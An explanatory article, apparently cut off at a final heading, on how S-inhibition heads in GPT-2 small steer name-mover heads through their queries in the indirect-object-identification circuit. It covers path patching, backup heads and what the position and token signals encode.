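# How S-inhibition heads steer name-mover heads through their queries in GPT-2

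## The task, the heads, and how one head changes another's query

S-inhibition heads are four attention heads in the middle layers of GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. An attention head is a component that moves information from one word of a text to another. Given the sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", GPT-2 small predicts "Mary", and the S-inhibition heads are a large part of the reason. Heads in later layers, called name movers, copy a name from earlier in the sentence to the output. The S-inhibition heads influence which name they copy by changing the query, the vector a name mover uses to search the sentence.

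*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) found and named these heads. The paper is a work of mechanistic interpretability, which uses a trained network's weights and activations to work out what procedure the network carries out. GPT-2 small has only 144 attention heads and the sentences follow a few fixed patterns, so other researchers could check the findings and use them to try new methods. *Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing* (Franco and Crovella, 2024) called the model on this task a "model organism" for such studies.

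### The task

Indirect object identification, or IOI, means completing a two-name sentence with the name that the sentence does not repeat. In the example "Mary" is the indirect object, IO for short. "John" is the subject and occurs twice: S1 is the first occurrence and S2 the second. END is the last token, here "to", where the model makes its prediction. (Tokens are the units into which a model cuts text. All the names in this task are one token long.)

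Wang and colleagues generated their sentences from 15 templates, taking names from a list of 100 English first names and places and objects from a short list of common words. Each template comes in two orders, one with the IO name first and one with the subject first, so a rule like "copy the first name" fails on part of the data. A rule that works is to collect the names, remove any that occurs twice, and output the one that remains.

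At END, the model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit, and converts these scores into probabilities. The logit difference is the logit of the IO name minus the logit of the subject's name. A difference of zero means the two names are equally probable, and each additional point multiplies the odds in favour of the IO name by e, about 2.7. Over 100,000 sentences, the mean logit difference was 3.56, or odds of about 35 to 1, and the IO name scored higher than the subject's name in 99.3 percent of cases.

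The mean probability of the IO name was only 49 percent, though. Roughly half the probability goes to words that are neither name, such as "the", so the 99.3 percent measures a choice between two candidates, which is easier than predicting the next word. The narrower measure is better for this question because a component that raises the scores of both names equally doesn't affect the choice between them, and its effect cancels in the logit difference.

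### What a head reads and writes

For each token, GPT-2 small keeps a running vector of 768 numbers, called the residual stream. It starts as the sum of two learned vectors, one for the token's identity and one for its position. Each of the 12 layers then adds the outputs of 12 attention heads and an MLP, a small feed-forward network that works on each token separately. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the residual stream as a communication channel that does no processing of its own, where what one layer adds stays for later layers to read unless a layer in between removes it. The vector that layer 9 reads is therefore a sum in which each earlier head's output is a separate term, and the derivation below relies on this.

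Heads are the only components that carry information from one token to another. Take a head at work at END. It multiplies the residual vector at END by a matrix W_Q to get a query, a vector of 64 numbers. It multiplies the residual vector at each token by a second matrix, W_K, to get that token's key, and by a third, W_V, to get its value. The dot product of the query with a key, divided by 8 (the square root of 64), is the scaled score of that token. With the small constant vectors b_Q and b_K that GPT-2 also adds, as Franco and Crovella write it out, the score of token j is

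score(j) = (x_END · W_Q + b_Q) · (x_j · W_K + b_K) / 8

where x_j is the residual vector at token j. The head then applies the softmax function: it raises e to each score and divides by the total, which gives a set of positive weights that sum to one. These weights are the head's attention. The head adds up the values in proportion to the weights, passes the sum through a fourth matrix, W_O, and adds the result to the residual stream at END.

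A head cannot attend to later tokens, because the model sets their scores to minus infinity before the softmax. The attention weights must also sum to one, so a head with no useful information to move still has to attend to something. In GPT-2, this is normally the first token.

The four matrices work in pairs. W_Q and W_K affect the score only through their product, the QK matrix, which determines where the head attends. W_V and W_O multiply into the OV matrix, which determines what the head writes once it has attended. Elhage and colleagues stress that the two are separable, so the choice of source token does not affect how the head transforms what it reads there. A name mover's copying can therefore be tested without computing its attention. Wang and colleagues took the residual vector at a name token just after the first MLP, multiplied it by a name mover's OV matrix, and converted the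 result into logits, as if the head had attended only to that name. For each of the three name movers, the same name was among the top five tokens more than 95 percent of the time, compared with less than 20 percent for an average head. A name mover therefore copies nearly any name it attends to, so the right name must be selected through its attention.

### Three ways for one head to affect another

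An earlier head's output can change the queries, keys or values that a later head computes, which Elhage and colleagues call query, key and value composition. Query and key composition change where the later head attends. Value composition changes only what the later head reads from the positions it attends to, so the two heads together act much like a single head with its own attention pattern and OV matrix (a "virtual attention head").

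IOI contains an instance of each kind of composition, and *Talking Heads* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2024) uses them as its test cases. In the key composition, a previous-token head writes at each token some information about the token before it, and an induction head reads this through its keys, which lets it find the word that followed an earlier occurrence of the current word. In the value composition, a duplicate-token head writes at S2 that the name has occurred before, and an S-inhibition head reads this through its values when it attends to S2. The query composition, which steers the copying, happens at END, where the S-inhibition head writes its output and a name mover forms its query from a residual vector that now includes that output.

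The circuit that Wang and colleagues describe has 26 heads in seven classes. Head 9.6 is head 6 in layer 9, counting from zero. The name movers are 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0, and their attention from END to the IO name averages 0.59. The S-inhibition heads are 7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10, and their attention from END to S2 averages 0.51. The information they read there comes from duplicate-token heads and induction heads. The duplicate-token heads (0.1, 3.0 and, less cleanly, 0.10) attend from S2 back to S1. The induction heads (5.5, 6.9 and, less cleanly, 5.8 and 5.9) attend from S2 to the token after S1 and depend on the previous-token heads 2.2 and 4.11. The other ten heads act at the output. Two negative name movers, 10.7 and 11.10, lower the score of the name they attend to, and eight backup name movers take over much of the copying when an experimenter disables the regular ones.

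### Why the steering has to go through the query

Wang and colleagues identified the four S-inhibition heads by path patching, which replaces a head's output only in the input to chosen later heads. Even without an experiment, there is a reason to look at the query first. The sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave a drink to" differs from the example by one word, which changes the right answer to "John". The two sentences are the same up to the comma, and no head can draw on later tokens, so the first "Mary" has the same residual vector in both sentences at every layer, as does the first "John". A name mover therefore computes the same keys and values for those two tokens in both sentences. Any shift in its attention from one to the other must therefore come through the query at END.

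Wang and colleagues make a milder version of this argument, saying that the IO token's key probably holds little task-specific information because the token comes so early in the sentence. In fact, the keys at the first mentions of the two names cannot show which name is repeated, because both mentions come before S2. The key at S2 could well mark the name as a repeat, since S2 comes after S1. A name mover might attend less to S2 partly because of such a mark, but this would not explain why it attends less to S1.

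### The arithmetic of a changed query

Suppose that an earlier head adds a vector d to the residual stream at END. The query of a name mover then changes by d · W_Q. Putting this into the formula for the score, and leaving aside for the moment the normalization that GPT-2 applies before each layer, the score of token j changes by

d · W_QK · x_j / 8 + d · W_Q · b_K / 8

where W_QK is W_Q times the transpose of W_K. The second term does not depend on j. It raises or lowers the scores of all tokens by the same amount, and such a shift has no effect on attention: adding a constant c to every score multiplies each term of the softmax by e to the power c, above and below the fraction line, and the factor cancels. Only the first term can move attention around.

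The same reasoning applies to the two names. The ratio of the attention on IO to the attention on S1 is e raised to the difference of their scores. So the vector d changes the balance between the names only as far as it changes the gap between their scores, and it changes the gap by

d · W_QK · (x_IO − x_S1) / 8

As an invented example, suppose both names start with a scaled score of 2.0, so the name mover attends to them equally. The signal from the S-inhibition heads adds 0.5 to the score of IO and subtracts 1.5 from the score of S1, making the scores 2.5 and 0.5. The gap of 2.0 gives odds of e squared, or about 7.4 to 1, so the attention on the two names splits 88 to 12. Since the name mover copies what it attends to, it now mostly writes "Mary". The gap of 2.0 corresponds to a difference of 16 between the two dot products before they are divided by 8.

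A signal that left IO's score unchanged and lowered S1's by 2.0 would give the same split between the two names. Their absolute scores matter only in competition with tokens that are not names. If the invented example also includes the first token of the sentence, at a fixed score of 2.0, each of the three tokens gets a third of the attention without any signal. The signal of +0.5 and −1.5 puts 57 percent on IO, 8 percent on S1 and 35 percent on the first token. The signal of 0 and −2.0 puts 47 percent on IO, 6 percent on S1 and 47 percent on the first token. The two names still divide their share 88 to 12, but the name mover copies less strongly because more of its attention goes to the first token, where there is nothing to copy.

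Because the formula is linear in d, the effects of four similar heads on the score add up, just as their outputs add up at END, but their effects on attention do not add up in the same way. Suppose each head contributes 0.5 to the gap of 2.0. The first head alone moves the split from 50–50 to 62–38, while removing one head when the other three are in place moves it only from 88–12 to 82–18. An experimenter who disables the heads one at a time will see small effects and may underrate each head, though all four contribute equally to the score.

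The size of an earlier head's output at END is a poor guide to its effect on where a name mover attends. The name mover's QK matrix has 768 rows and columns, but it passes through the 64 numbers of the query, so its rank is at most 64. Most directions in the residual stream at END therefore have no influence on the name mover's attention. An earlier head may write a large vector at END that leaves the query of head 9.9 unchanged, while a much smaller vector in the right direction can move the attention from one name to the other.

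### Where the arithmetic is only approximate

GPT-2 applies layer norm to the residual vector before each layer reads it. Elhage and colleagues point out that most of this operation is a fixed linear map, which one can absorb into the neighbouring weight matrices. The rest is a division by the spread of the vector's entries, which varies between tokens and between sentences. On the query side, this divides the effect of d by the spread at END. A large d also increases that spread, which slightly weakens everything else in the query. On the key side, the divisor differs between IO and S1. The formula for the gap still holds if x_IO and x_S1 stand for the normalized vectors and d for its share of the normalized vector at END, but the weights alone no longer determine the effect.

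The derivation also follows only the direct route. Heads 7.3 and 7.9 write in layer 7, and the stream then passes through the MLPs of layers 7 and 8 and all the heads of layer 8 before it reaches a name mover in layer 9. Any of these may respond to d and add to the stream. How much this matters is not well understood. Wang and colleagues found that GPT-2 small still does the task when they knock out any single MLP after the first layer, but that the mean logit difference falls to −1.1 when they knock out all of them at once. They left the role of the MLPs to later work. It seems safest to treat the formula as an account of how the signal enters the query, and to leave open what happens to the signal between layers 7 and 9.

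### What the keys must contain

The change in the gap depends on x_IO minus x_S1. If the two residual vectors were the same in every direction the signal picks out, both scores would shift equally and the gap would stay the same, however strong the signal. So the keys at the first mentions of the two names must already differ in some direction that the signal can use. The two obvious candidates are the token and position embeddings, which GPT-2 adds to the stream before the first layer.

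One is the identity of the name. The residual vector at S1 contains the vector for "John" and the one at IO contains the vector for "Mary", so a signal at END that amounts to "less of John" lowers the score of any token that carries "John", including both S1 and S2. For this to work, the S-inhibition head has to carry John's identity from S2 to END, and the name mover's QK matrix has to turn a match between the query's copy of that identity and the key's copy into a negative number. One would ordinarily expect a match to increase attention, so the two heads must have learned the minus sign together in training, in the S-inhibition head's OV matrix and the name mover's QK matrix.

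The other candidate is position information. Position vectors are "kind of like token addresses", as Elhage and colleagues put it, and a head can copy a token's address without copying the token's identity. Such a signal lowers the attention score of the token at a given position, whichever name is there. The signal need not encode the raw position, since earlier heads could have written something more useful at each name, such as whether it is the first or second name in the sentence. Merullo and colleagues lean towards this view. They could shift head 9.9's attention towards the first or second name with a signal that held no information about either name, and they suggest that the keys of earlier tokens store something like an index into a list.

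Wang and colleagues found that the S-inhibition heads send both a token signal and a position signal. The arithmetic is the same for both, and their contributions to the score add.

In either case, the signal doesn't need to contain the IO name. The S-inhibition heads attend mostly to S2, where they can read which name is repeated and where it first appeared. This is enough because once attention to S1 is suppressed, IO is the name that remains, and the name mover reads its identity directly from the IO token through its own OV matrix. "Mary" therefore reaches END only through the name mover. The query doesn't have to match "Mary" in particular, provided that the name mover attends to names in general.

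This division of labour isn't enough to settle the answer when a sentence has a third name. Suppose that Mary, John and Ann go to the store and John gives a drink to someone. The S-inhibition heads can rule out "John", but a signal that only lowers that name's score doesn't change the odds between "Mary" and "Ann", so something else in the model has to choose between them.

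## Tracing which heads write into the name movers' queries

Layers 0 to 8 of GPT-2 small contain 108 heads, and each adds a vector to the residual stream at END before the first name movers form their queries. The formula for the score gap applies to all 108. To find the few whose vectors matter, Wang and colleagues introduced path patching, which changes one head's output only in the inputs to chosen later heads.

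Activation patching, the simpler method, replaces a head's output with its output on another prompt and recomputes everything after it. This shows whether the head affects the answer, but not by which route. Head 7.9 could affect the answer by changing the query of head 9.9, by changing what head 8.6 does in the next layer, or by writing directly to the output. Path patching measures the effect of one route at a time.

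### The procedure

The method needs two prompts, a sender, and a set of receivers. In this example, the original prompt is "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The new prompt uses the same template with three unrelated names, such as "When Alice and Tom went to the store, Paul gave a drink to", so no name is repeated. The sender is head 8.6, and the receivers are the queries of heads 9.6, 9.9, and 10.0 at END.

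1. Run the model on both prompts and record the output of every head.
2. Start a third run, on the original prompt. Hold every head at its recorded output for that prompt, except 8.6, which gets its output from the new prompt. Let the MLPs and layer norms recompute.
3. In this third run, compute the name movers' queries from the altered residual stream and save them.
4. Run the model on the original prompt once more with all heads free to respond, and overwrite only the name movers' queries with the saved ones.
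5. Compare the logit difference in this last run with that of the untouched model, and average the change over many pairs of prompts. Wang and colleagues used more than 200.

Holding the other heads fixed in the third run blocks indirect paths through them. A sender in layer 7 can't affect a name mover through a head in layer 8, because that head keeps its original output. In the last run, the sender's original output is restored, so only the three name-mover queries are changed from an ordinary run. Any drop in the logit difference therefore comes from them. The first two runs can be reused for every sender, and each additional sender requires two more.

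### Why Wang and colleagues looked at the queries

Wang and colleagues ran this experiment only for the name movers' queries. They left out the values because of their copying test, and the keys because the IO token comes so early in the sentence.

The argument about the keys is sound for the choice between the two first mentions, but Wang and colleagues report no path patching into the name movers' keys to test it. Such a test would be useful because, when they traced the circuit one step further back, path patching into the keys of the S-inhibition heads revealed three heads that they had not identified before (0.10, 5.8 and 5.9).

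Franco and Crovella later partly filled this gap with a trace that uses a single run of the model and follows the source token as well as END. They found that heads very early in the model add the features that name movers use to recognize the IO token. When they removed such contributions from 10.0's input at the IO token, the head's attention score fell, and the logit difference generally fell too. For head 9.9, the strength of the key-side signal cleanly separated names from other words.

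The keys matter because they mark a token as a name, and so as worth attending to, but they don't help determine which name is repeated.

### The four heads and what they do to attention

In the sweep over queries, four sender heads stood out (7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10), because patching any one of them significantly reduced the logit difference. When Wang and colleagues patched all four at once, the name movers' attention shifted from IO towards S1. They named the heads "S-inhibition" heads based on this joint result, which shows that the heads' normal output reduces the name movers' attention to the subject.

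The paper plots both results but gives no numbers for them in the text. It does give numbers for a related test, in which Wang and colleagues knocked out whole heads by replacing each head's output with its average over sentences with three random names. They computed this average separately for each template, so the knockout removed the information about the names but kept the grammatical information. They did this inside the 26-head circuit, with every other head in the model already knocked out.

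| S-inhibition heads left in the circuit | Logit difference |
|---|---|
| All four | 2.62 |
| Only 8.10 | 1.01 |
| Only 7.9 | 0.92 |
| Only 8.6 | 0.86 |
| Only 7.3 | 0.43 |
| None | 0.24 |

Without the four heads, the circuit has almost no preference between the names. Restoring them one at a time increases the preference by 0.77, 0.68, 0.62 and 0.19. These add up to 2.26, close to the difference of 2.38 between the first and last rows. Head 7.3 is clearly the weakest. These figures include every route by which the heads affect the answer, so they indicate the heads' total effect, not their effect through the queries alone.

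Franco and Crovella's trace identifies most of the heads on the list. On the query side, 8.6 was a prominent contributor to both 9.9 and 10.0, and 7.3 and 7.9 also contributed to 9.9. The trace did not identify 8.10, which restored the most in the knockout test, possibly because it counts only positive contributions to the score of the token a head attends to, which for a name mover is normally IO. It would largely miss a head that works mainly by lowering the score of S1.

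### Choices that change the answer

Wang and colleagues always used three random names for the new prompt in path patching. They could instead have swapped the subject, so that "John gave a drink to" becomes "Mary gave a drink to". The random-name prompt has no repeated name, so patching the sender roughly deletes its signal about which name is repeated, whereas the swapped prompt repeats the other name, so patching reverses that signal.

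In the invented example, four equal heads together split the attention on the two names 88–12. Deleting one head's contribution moves the split to 82–18, while reversing that contribution halves the score gap to 1.0 and moves the split to 73–27. Patching all four heads using random names moves the split to 50–50, and patching them using the swapped subject reverses it to 12–88.

The swap is thus the more sensitive test, and it changes a single word. Its weakness is that both prompts repeat a name. A head that reports only that some name occurs twice, without reporting which, may write the same thing on both prompts, and the swap will miss it. Random names catch such a head, so they seem the better choice for a first search, with the swap as a follow-up on the heads it finds. (Wang and colleagues did use swapped names later, in six counterfactual datasets for reading the content of the signal.)

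Researchers can also patch one sender at a time or several together. Patching single senders is necessary to identify what each head does, but the softmax can make each of several similar heads look weak when the others are still in place. Patching them together avoids this but doesn't show which heads contributed. Path patching a set also leaves out any influence its heads have on one another, because the method holds the other heads fixed. Wang and colleagues switched to activation patching to study the signal's content partly for this reason, since later name movers, backup heads and negative heads depend on earlier heads of the same kinds.

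Attention is the most direct measure, because an S-inhibition head that steers a name mover through its query must change the name mover's attention. The logit difference shows whether that change matters for the answer, but it also includes the effects of later heads responding to the change. The two measures can move in opposite directions. When Franco and Crovella removed the incoming signals at head 9.6 alone, its attention score fell, as expected, but the score of the IO name rose, and it rose more where the attention score fell further.

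They take this as a hint that 9.6 has a different role from the other name movers. Wang and colleagues' knockout table has a similar oddity. The logit difference was 1.91 after they removed 9.9 and 10.0 from the circuit, and it rose to 2.11 when they removed 9.6 as well. Anyone who judged the link into 9.6 by the logit difference alone might conclude that the S-inhibition heads do harm there. It's safer to report both measures for each name mover separately.

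Finally, the MLPs can recompute or stay frozen in the third run. Wang and colleagues let them recompute, so their "direct effect" includes whatever the MLPs between sender and receiver compute from the signal. This is reasonable for testing whether one head influences another without going through a third. Freezing the MLPs as well would leave only the vector the sender writes, which is d in the formula for the score gap. Comparing the two versions would show how much of the signal passes through the MLPs, which can't be determined from the arithmetic.

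### Backup heads

Knocking out all three name movers reduced the logit difference by only 5 percent, although Wang and colleagues had expected the model to fail at the task. Other heads had taken over, and the researchers identified them by running path patching again with the name movers knocked out. They kept the eight heads that belonged to no other class and had a direct effect above 2 percent, and called them backup name movers.

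Four of the eight heads (9.0, 10.1, 10.6 and 10.10) behave much like ordinary name movers, while 10.2 and 11.9 attend equally to IO and S1 and copy both. Head 11.2 prefers S1, and 9.7 attends to S2 and lowers that name's score. The negative name movers also suppressed the right answer less than before, and 10.7 began to promote it. Wang and colleagues guessed that the model learned this robustness from dropout, a training method that randomly disables parts of a network, but they did not test the idea.

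This matters for path patching because the last run recomputes all the later heads. When the altered queries make the name movers copy "Mary" less, the backup heads may copy it more, and the logit difference then falls by less than the change in the name movers alone would cause. Measuring the attention of 9.6 and 9.9 avoids this problem, because the heads that compensate are in the same layer or later and cannot affect that attention.

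In *Copy Suppression* (2023), a study of a single GPT-2 head, McDougall and colleagues examined how later heads compensate when the name movers are disabled. They compared each later head's contribution to the logit difference before and after disabling the name movers, and took its share of the total change as its share of the compensation. Disabling the layer 9 name movers changed the direct effects of all the downstream heads. They also found that the name movers increase some of these heads' attention to names and decrease others'. Because the name movers write at END, they must do this largely by changing the later heads' queries, as the S-inhibition heads do to the name movers.

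Rushing and Nanda found such self-repair across model sizes and families in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024). The repair was imperfect, so disabling a head still caused a small but noticeable change in the output. Disabling a single head and measuring the logit difference should therefore understate the head's importance more often than miss it completely.

Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, prove that a perfectly dormant backup can look identical to an irrelevant component in any score that measures single components in the intact model. They therefore measure each head's effect twice, in the intact model and after removing a chosen set of heads, and rank the heads by how much the effect grows.

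With the three name movers removed, this ranking placed a documented backup above a randomly chosen other head 94 percent of the time, compared with 67 percent for the best method that used only the intact model. Removing other sets of three heads, matched for depth and damage, lowered the figure to about 40 percent, so the ranking depends on which heads are removed and not only on how much damage the removal causes. When Gong and colleagues measured the damage again, removing the name movers changed the logit difference by 0.28 from a starting value of 2.57, or about 11 percent. Removing the name movers and their backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the individual effects.

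Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, dispute the picture of a backup that switches on. They vary the signal of an important component in steps, from +1 (intact) through 0 (removed) to −1 (reversed), and describe the contribution of a later component r as

E_r(λ) = own_r + γ_r λ

where λ is the strength of the signal, own_r is what r contributes without it, and γ_r is a fixed slope. If the slope is negative, r works against the signal even in the intact model, and removing the signal merely releases r. In the IOI circuit, seven of the ten heads that their intervention could reach followed this law, and all seven had negative slopes.

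The two accounts can be reconciled. A head with own_r of 0.5 and a slope of −0.5 contributes nothing in the intact model, 0.5 when the signal is gone and 1.0 when it is reversed. It would look dormant in the first case and like a backup in the second. Ahmad and colleagues add that a single knockout cannot distinguish a head that switches on from one whose contribution changes linearly with the signal. The choice of counterfactual also matters, because random names put the signal near 0 and a swapped subject puts it at −1, so the later heads will compensate more in the second case. However, three of the ten heads did not fit the law, and most of the evidence for it comes from a true-or-false task in larger models.

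The four S-inhibition heads in GPT-2 small apparently have few backups, unlike the name movers. In their validation, Wang and colleagues removed each class of heads both from the circuit and from the whole model, and the results were always close. Since the circuit without S-inhibition heads drops to 0.24, the whole model must also lose most of its preference for the IO name, which is evidence against a strong backup. The original sweep would still have missed any head that writes into the queries only when these four are missing. Removing the four and repeating the sweep, as Wang and colleagues did for the name movers, is one way to look for such heads.

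### How much of the model the circuit accounts for

That comparison was part of a larger check. Wang and colleagues call a circuit faithful if it does the task about as well as the whole model when everything outside it is knocked out. Theirs fell short by 0.46 of the model's 3.56, so it recovered 87 percent of the logit difference. (This puts the circuit at 3.10, whereas the knockout table starts from 2.62. The two numbers should be the same, so anyone repeating the work should allow for some variation.)

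Faithfulness is a weak test of a circuit when the model has redundant components. If two identical circuits do the same job in parallel, either one alone is perfectly faithful, but a description of one misses half the mechanism. Wang and colleagues saw this with a smaller circuit that had no backup or negative heads yet came within 0.1 of the model, closer than the full circuit did.

They therefore also tested completeness, which requires the circuit and the model to stay alike under damage. Writing F for the mean logit difference, M for the model, C for the circuit and K for a set of heads to remove from both, the incompleteness score is

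|F(C without K) − F(M without K)|

and it should be small for every K. It was small when K was a random set of heads or a whole class. But when Wang and colleagues built K greedily, adding at each step the head from a random sample that changed the circuit's performance most, the score reached 3.09. That is 87 percent of the model's logit difference, a figure that happens to match the 87 percent recovered and has nothing to do with it.

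So the circuit stops behaving like the model when certain sets of heads are knocked out, and Wang and colleagues could not interpret these sets. They list four, each with at least one previous-token head and one induction head. Only one set includes an S-inhibition head (8.6). The parts missing from the circuit may therefore lie mostly earlier, where the model detects the repeated name, but four sets are too few to establish this. Gong and colleagues worked on the later end of the circuit. Adding the heads that their method ranked highest to a circuit without backups reduced its incompleteness from 0.47 to 0.24.

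### Language models that already know the circuit

The IOI circuit is now a common test for automated interpretability, where a language model plans and interprets the experiments. A correct list of heads is poor evidence that such a system works, because the language model may have read the answer during training. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) asked two models to describe the circuit from memory.

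Claude Opus 4.1 correctly named all three name movers and all four S-inhibition heads. It also listed 1.4 and 2.2 as duplicate-token heads, but 1.4 is not in the circuit and 2.2 is a previous-token head. GPT-5 did worse. It listed 7.6 and 7.9 as the S-inhibition heads, but only 7.9 is correct. It also described these heads as mainly lowering the subject's score directly at the output, with a secondary effect on the name movers. This is wrong, and patching the name movers' queries would have produced evidence against it.

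It is hard to tell from Claude's output whether it was relying on memory. While analysing heads, it did not mention recognizing the task, most of its explanations avoided the published terms, and its answers still contained mistakes. To test how far it relied on the evidence, Haklay and colleagues mixed the experimental results with randomly shuffled ones. Performance hardly changed at moderate levels of noise but fell sharply once the shuffled share passed 70 percent. The drop shows that the system used the results. Its steady performance at moderate noise could be due to memory or to enough structure remaining in the data.

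Their system was also given the list of heads and only had to explain them, so the experiment does not show that an agent can find the S-inhibition heads unaided. In a stricter test, the heads would be renumbered before the agent sees them, and the agent would be asked to measure quantities that the original paper does not report, such as how much head 9.9's attention shifts on new sentences when each sender is patched into that head's query.

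## What the signal says: the place of the repeated name and the name itself

Path patching shows that the S-inhibition heads change the name movers' queries, but it doesn't show what information the change contains. In an ordinary sentence, the token signal (which name is repeated) and the position signal (where that name first appeared) always occur together. Wang and colleagues built sentences in which the two signals conflict, to measure each one separately.

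### Six sets of sentences

Wang and colleagues altered their sentences in three ways. Applied to "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the alterations give:

- **New names, same order.** "When Alice and Tom went to the store, Tom gave a drink to". The repeated name still comes second, but it is no longer "John".
- **First mentions swapped.** "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to". "John" is still the repeated name, but it now comes first.
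- **The other name repeated.** "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave a drink to". The repeated name is now "Mary", and it comes first.

The researchers combined these alterations to make six datasets, one for each pairing of three token signals (the original name, a random name, the other name) with two position signals (original and inverted). They then used activation patching to replace the outputs of the four S-inhibition heads on the original sentence with their outputs on an altered one. The logit difference is always the score of "Mary" minus the score of "John", whatever names the altered sentence contains.

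| Token signal | Position signal kept | Position signal inverted |
|---|---|---|
| Original ("John") | 3.55 | −0.99 |
| Random name | 2.45 | −1.96 |
| Inverted ("Mary") | 1.77 | −3.16 |

The top left cell is the model's ordinary result. In the bottom right cell both signals are wrong, and the model favors "John" over "Mary" by odds of about 24 to 1, nearly as high as its usual odds for "Mary" over "John". The name movers attend to S1 and copy it, although the sentence hasn't changed.

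In two of the cells the signals conflict, and the model's preference follows position in both. It prefers "John" (−0.99) when the name is right but the position is wrong, and still prefers "Mary" (1.77) when the name is wrong but the position is right.

### The fitted formula and its missing constant

Wang and colleagues summarize the table as a sum of two effects:

logit difference ≈ 2.31 · S_pos + 0.99 · S_tok

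S_pos is 1 for the original position signal and −1 for the inverted one. S_tok is 1 for the original name, 0 for a random name and −1 for the other name. The reported mean error is 7 percent of the baseline. The last column below is calculated from the published values.

| S_pos | S_tok | Formula | Observed | Observed minus formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3.30 | 3.55 | +0.25 |
| 1 | 0 | 2.31 | 2.45 | +0.14 |
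| 1 | −1 | 1.32 | 1.77 | +0.45 |
| −1 | 1 | −1.32 | −0.99 | +0.33 |
| −1 | 0 | −2.31 | −1.96 | +0.35 |
| −1 | −1 | −3.30 | −3.16 | +0.14 |

All six observed values are above the formula's values, by 0.28 on average. A least-squares fit to the six cells that includes a constant gives the published coefficients, 2.31 and 0.99, plus a constant of 0.28 that the formula omits. Adding this constant reduces the mean error from 0.28 to 0.10.

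The constant represents a small preference for the IO name that doesn't depend on what the four heads write. Its size is close to the 0.24 that remained when Wang and colleagues removed all four heads from their circuit. That experiment used the 26-head circuit and this one uses the whole model, so the agreement may be partly luck. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, quotes the formula without the constant and uses it in its causal model of the task.

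The table also shows that the two effects roughly add. Inverting the position signal lowers the logit difference by 4.54, 4.41 or 4.93, depending on the token signal. The query arithmetic doesn't guarantee this, since it makes the signals add only in the name movers' attention scores.

The position signal is about 2.3 times as strong as the token signal, measured by the effect of fully inverting each one. The position signal has no neutral value in these data, because a repeated name must come either first or second unless both names repeat.

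### Where the position signal comes from

The S-inhibition heads attend to S2, so the position of S1 probably reaches them through what the duplicate-token and induction heads write there. Wang and colleagues tested this by patching in those heads' outputs from sentences with altered position signals. This lowered the logit difference by at least 88 percent as much as patching the S-inhibition heads themselves.

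They then patched the same earlier heads from sentences with a different repeated name in the same position, which produced less than 8 percent of the drop. The largest drop in the table is 6.71 points, and 8 percent of that is 0.54, whereas a random token signal in the S-inhibition heads causes a drop of 1.10. At least half of the token signal must therefore reach the S-inhibition heads some other way. The most likely source is the residual vector at S2, which starts from the embedding of "John" and which the S-inhibition heads read directly.

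So the two signals reach END through the same four heads but have largely different origins. Wang and colleagues did not work out how an induction head, which normally helps predict the next word, supplies the position signal.

### Distance or order

"Position" here could mean the absolute position of S1 in the text, its distance from S2, or its rank as the first or second name. Wang and colleagues expected it to be mostly the distance. Their evidence was that patching in S-inhibition outputs from sentences with longer prefixes left the logit difference almost unchanged (3.56 before and 3.57 after).

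This rules out absolute position, because a longer prefix shifts every name. However, the prefix preserves both the distance from S1 to S2 and the order of the names, so it can't distinguish between the two. The six datasets can't either, because whenever the order changes, the distance does too. In the example, S1 is six tokens before S2 when "John" comes second and eight tokens before it when "John" comes first.

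Later papers generally interpret the signal in terms of order. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) describes the main part of the signal as an instruction not to attend to the name in first or second position, and cites Wang and colleagues' appendix, although that appendix leans towards distance. *MIB* also defines the position signal as "first or second". Both papers restate the interpretation without adding evidence for it. Merullo and colleagues provide better evidence, since they shifted head 9.9's attention between the two names by scaling one component of head 8.10, but their result also leaves open how the model tells the first name from the second.

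### The word "and"

*Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (Kissane, Krzyzanowski et al., 2024) looks for the signal where it originates. A sparse autoencoder is a small network trained to rewrite an activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Researchers call these directions features and try to infer what each one represents from the texts where it is most active.

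Kissane and colleagues decomposed the attention output of layer 5, which contains induction head 5.5, and set the features active at S2 to zero one at a time. Hundreds of features were active there at least once, but only three lowered the mean logit difference by more than 0.2 when set to zero. All three were active on repeated words. Two seemed to mark a word whose earlier occurrence came before "and", and these mattered when the subject came first. The third seemed to mark a word whose earlier occurrence came after "and", and it mattered when the IO name came first. The same three stood out when Kissane and colleagues patched features only into the values of the S-inhibition heads.

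They then tested the idea without the autoencoders, by replacing the attention outputs of layers 5 and 6 at S2 with those from an altered prompt. On their scale, the intact model scores 100 percent and a model with these outputs set to zero scores 0 percent.

One altered prompt had different names throughout, filler text at the front and more filler between S1 and S2. Only the place of the repeated name relative to "and" stayed the same, and the model kept 93 percent of the logit difference. Another prompt changed only the word "and", to "alongside", and the model kept only 43 percent. Five other replacements for "and" gave between 29 percent ("including") and 68 percent ("plus").

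The 93 percent is strong evidence that the signal doesn't depend on distance, at least for what layers 5 and 6 contribute, because the filler changed the distance. The result for "alongside" is evidence that the signal doesn't just mark the second name in the sentence, because the order of the names was the same. Kissane and colleagues conclude that the signal depends solely on the place relative to "and". That seems too strong, because it doesn't by itself explain the remaining 43 percent. Some of that may have nothing to do with position, since setting the outputs to zero also removes everything else that the two layers write at S2, but some may be information about order that doesn't need the word "and".

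Wang and colleagues could not have noticed this with their own sentences. In all 15 of their templates, "and" follows the first name and a verb follows the second, so being first and being followed by "and" always go together.

The templates also suggest how an induction head can supply the position of the repeated name. At S2, the head attends to the token after S1. If "John" came first, that token is "and", so the head predicts "and" as the next token. The prediction is wrong, but a later head can use it as a sign that the repeated name came first. *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (Ge, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) reports such a feature. In "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the bag to", the second "John" activated an induction feature that raised the score of "and".

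### What the name movers match it with

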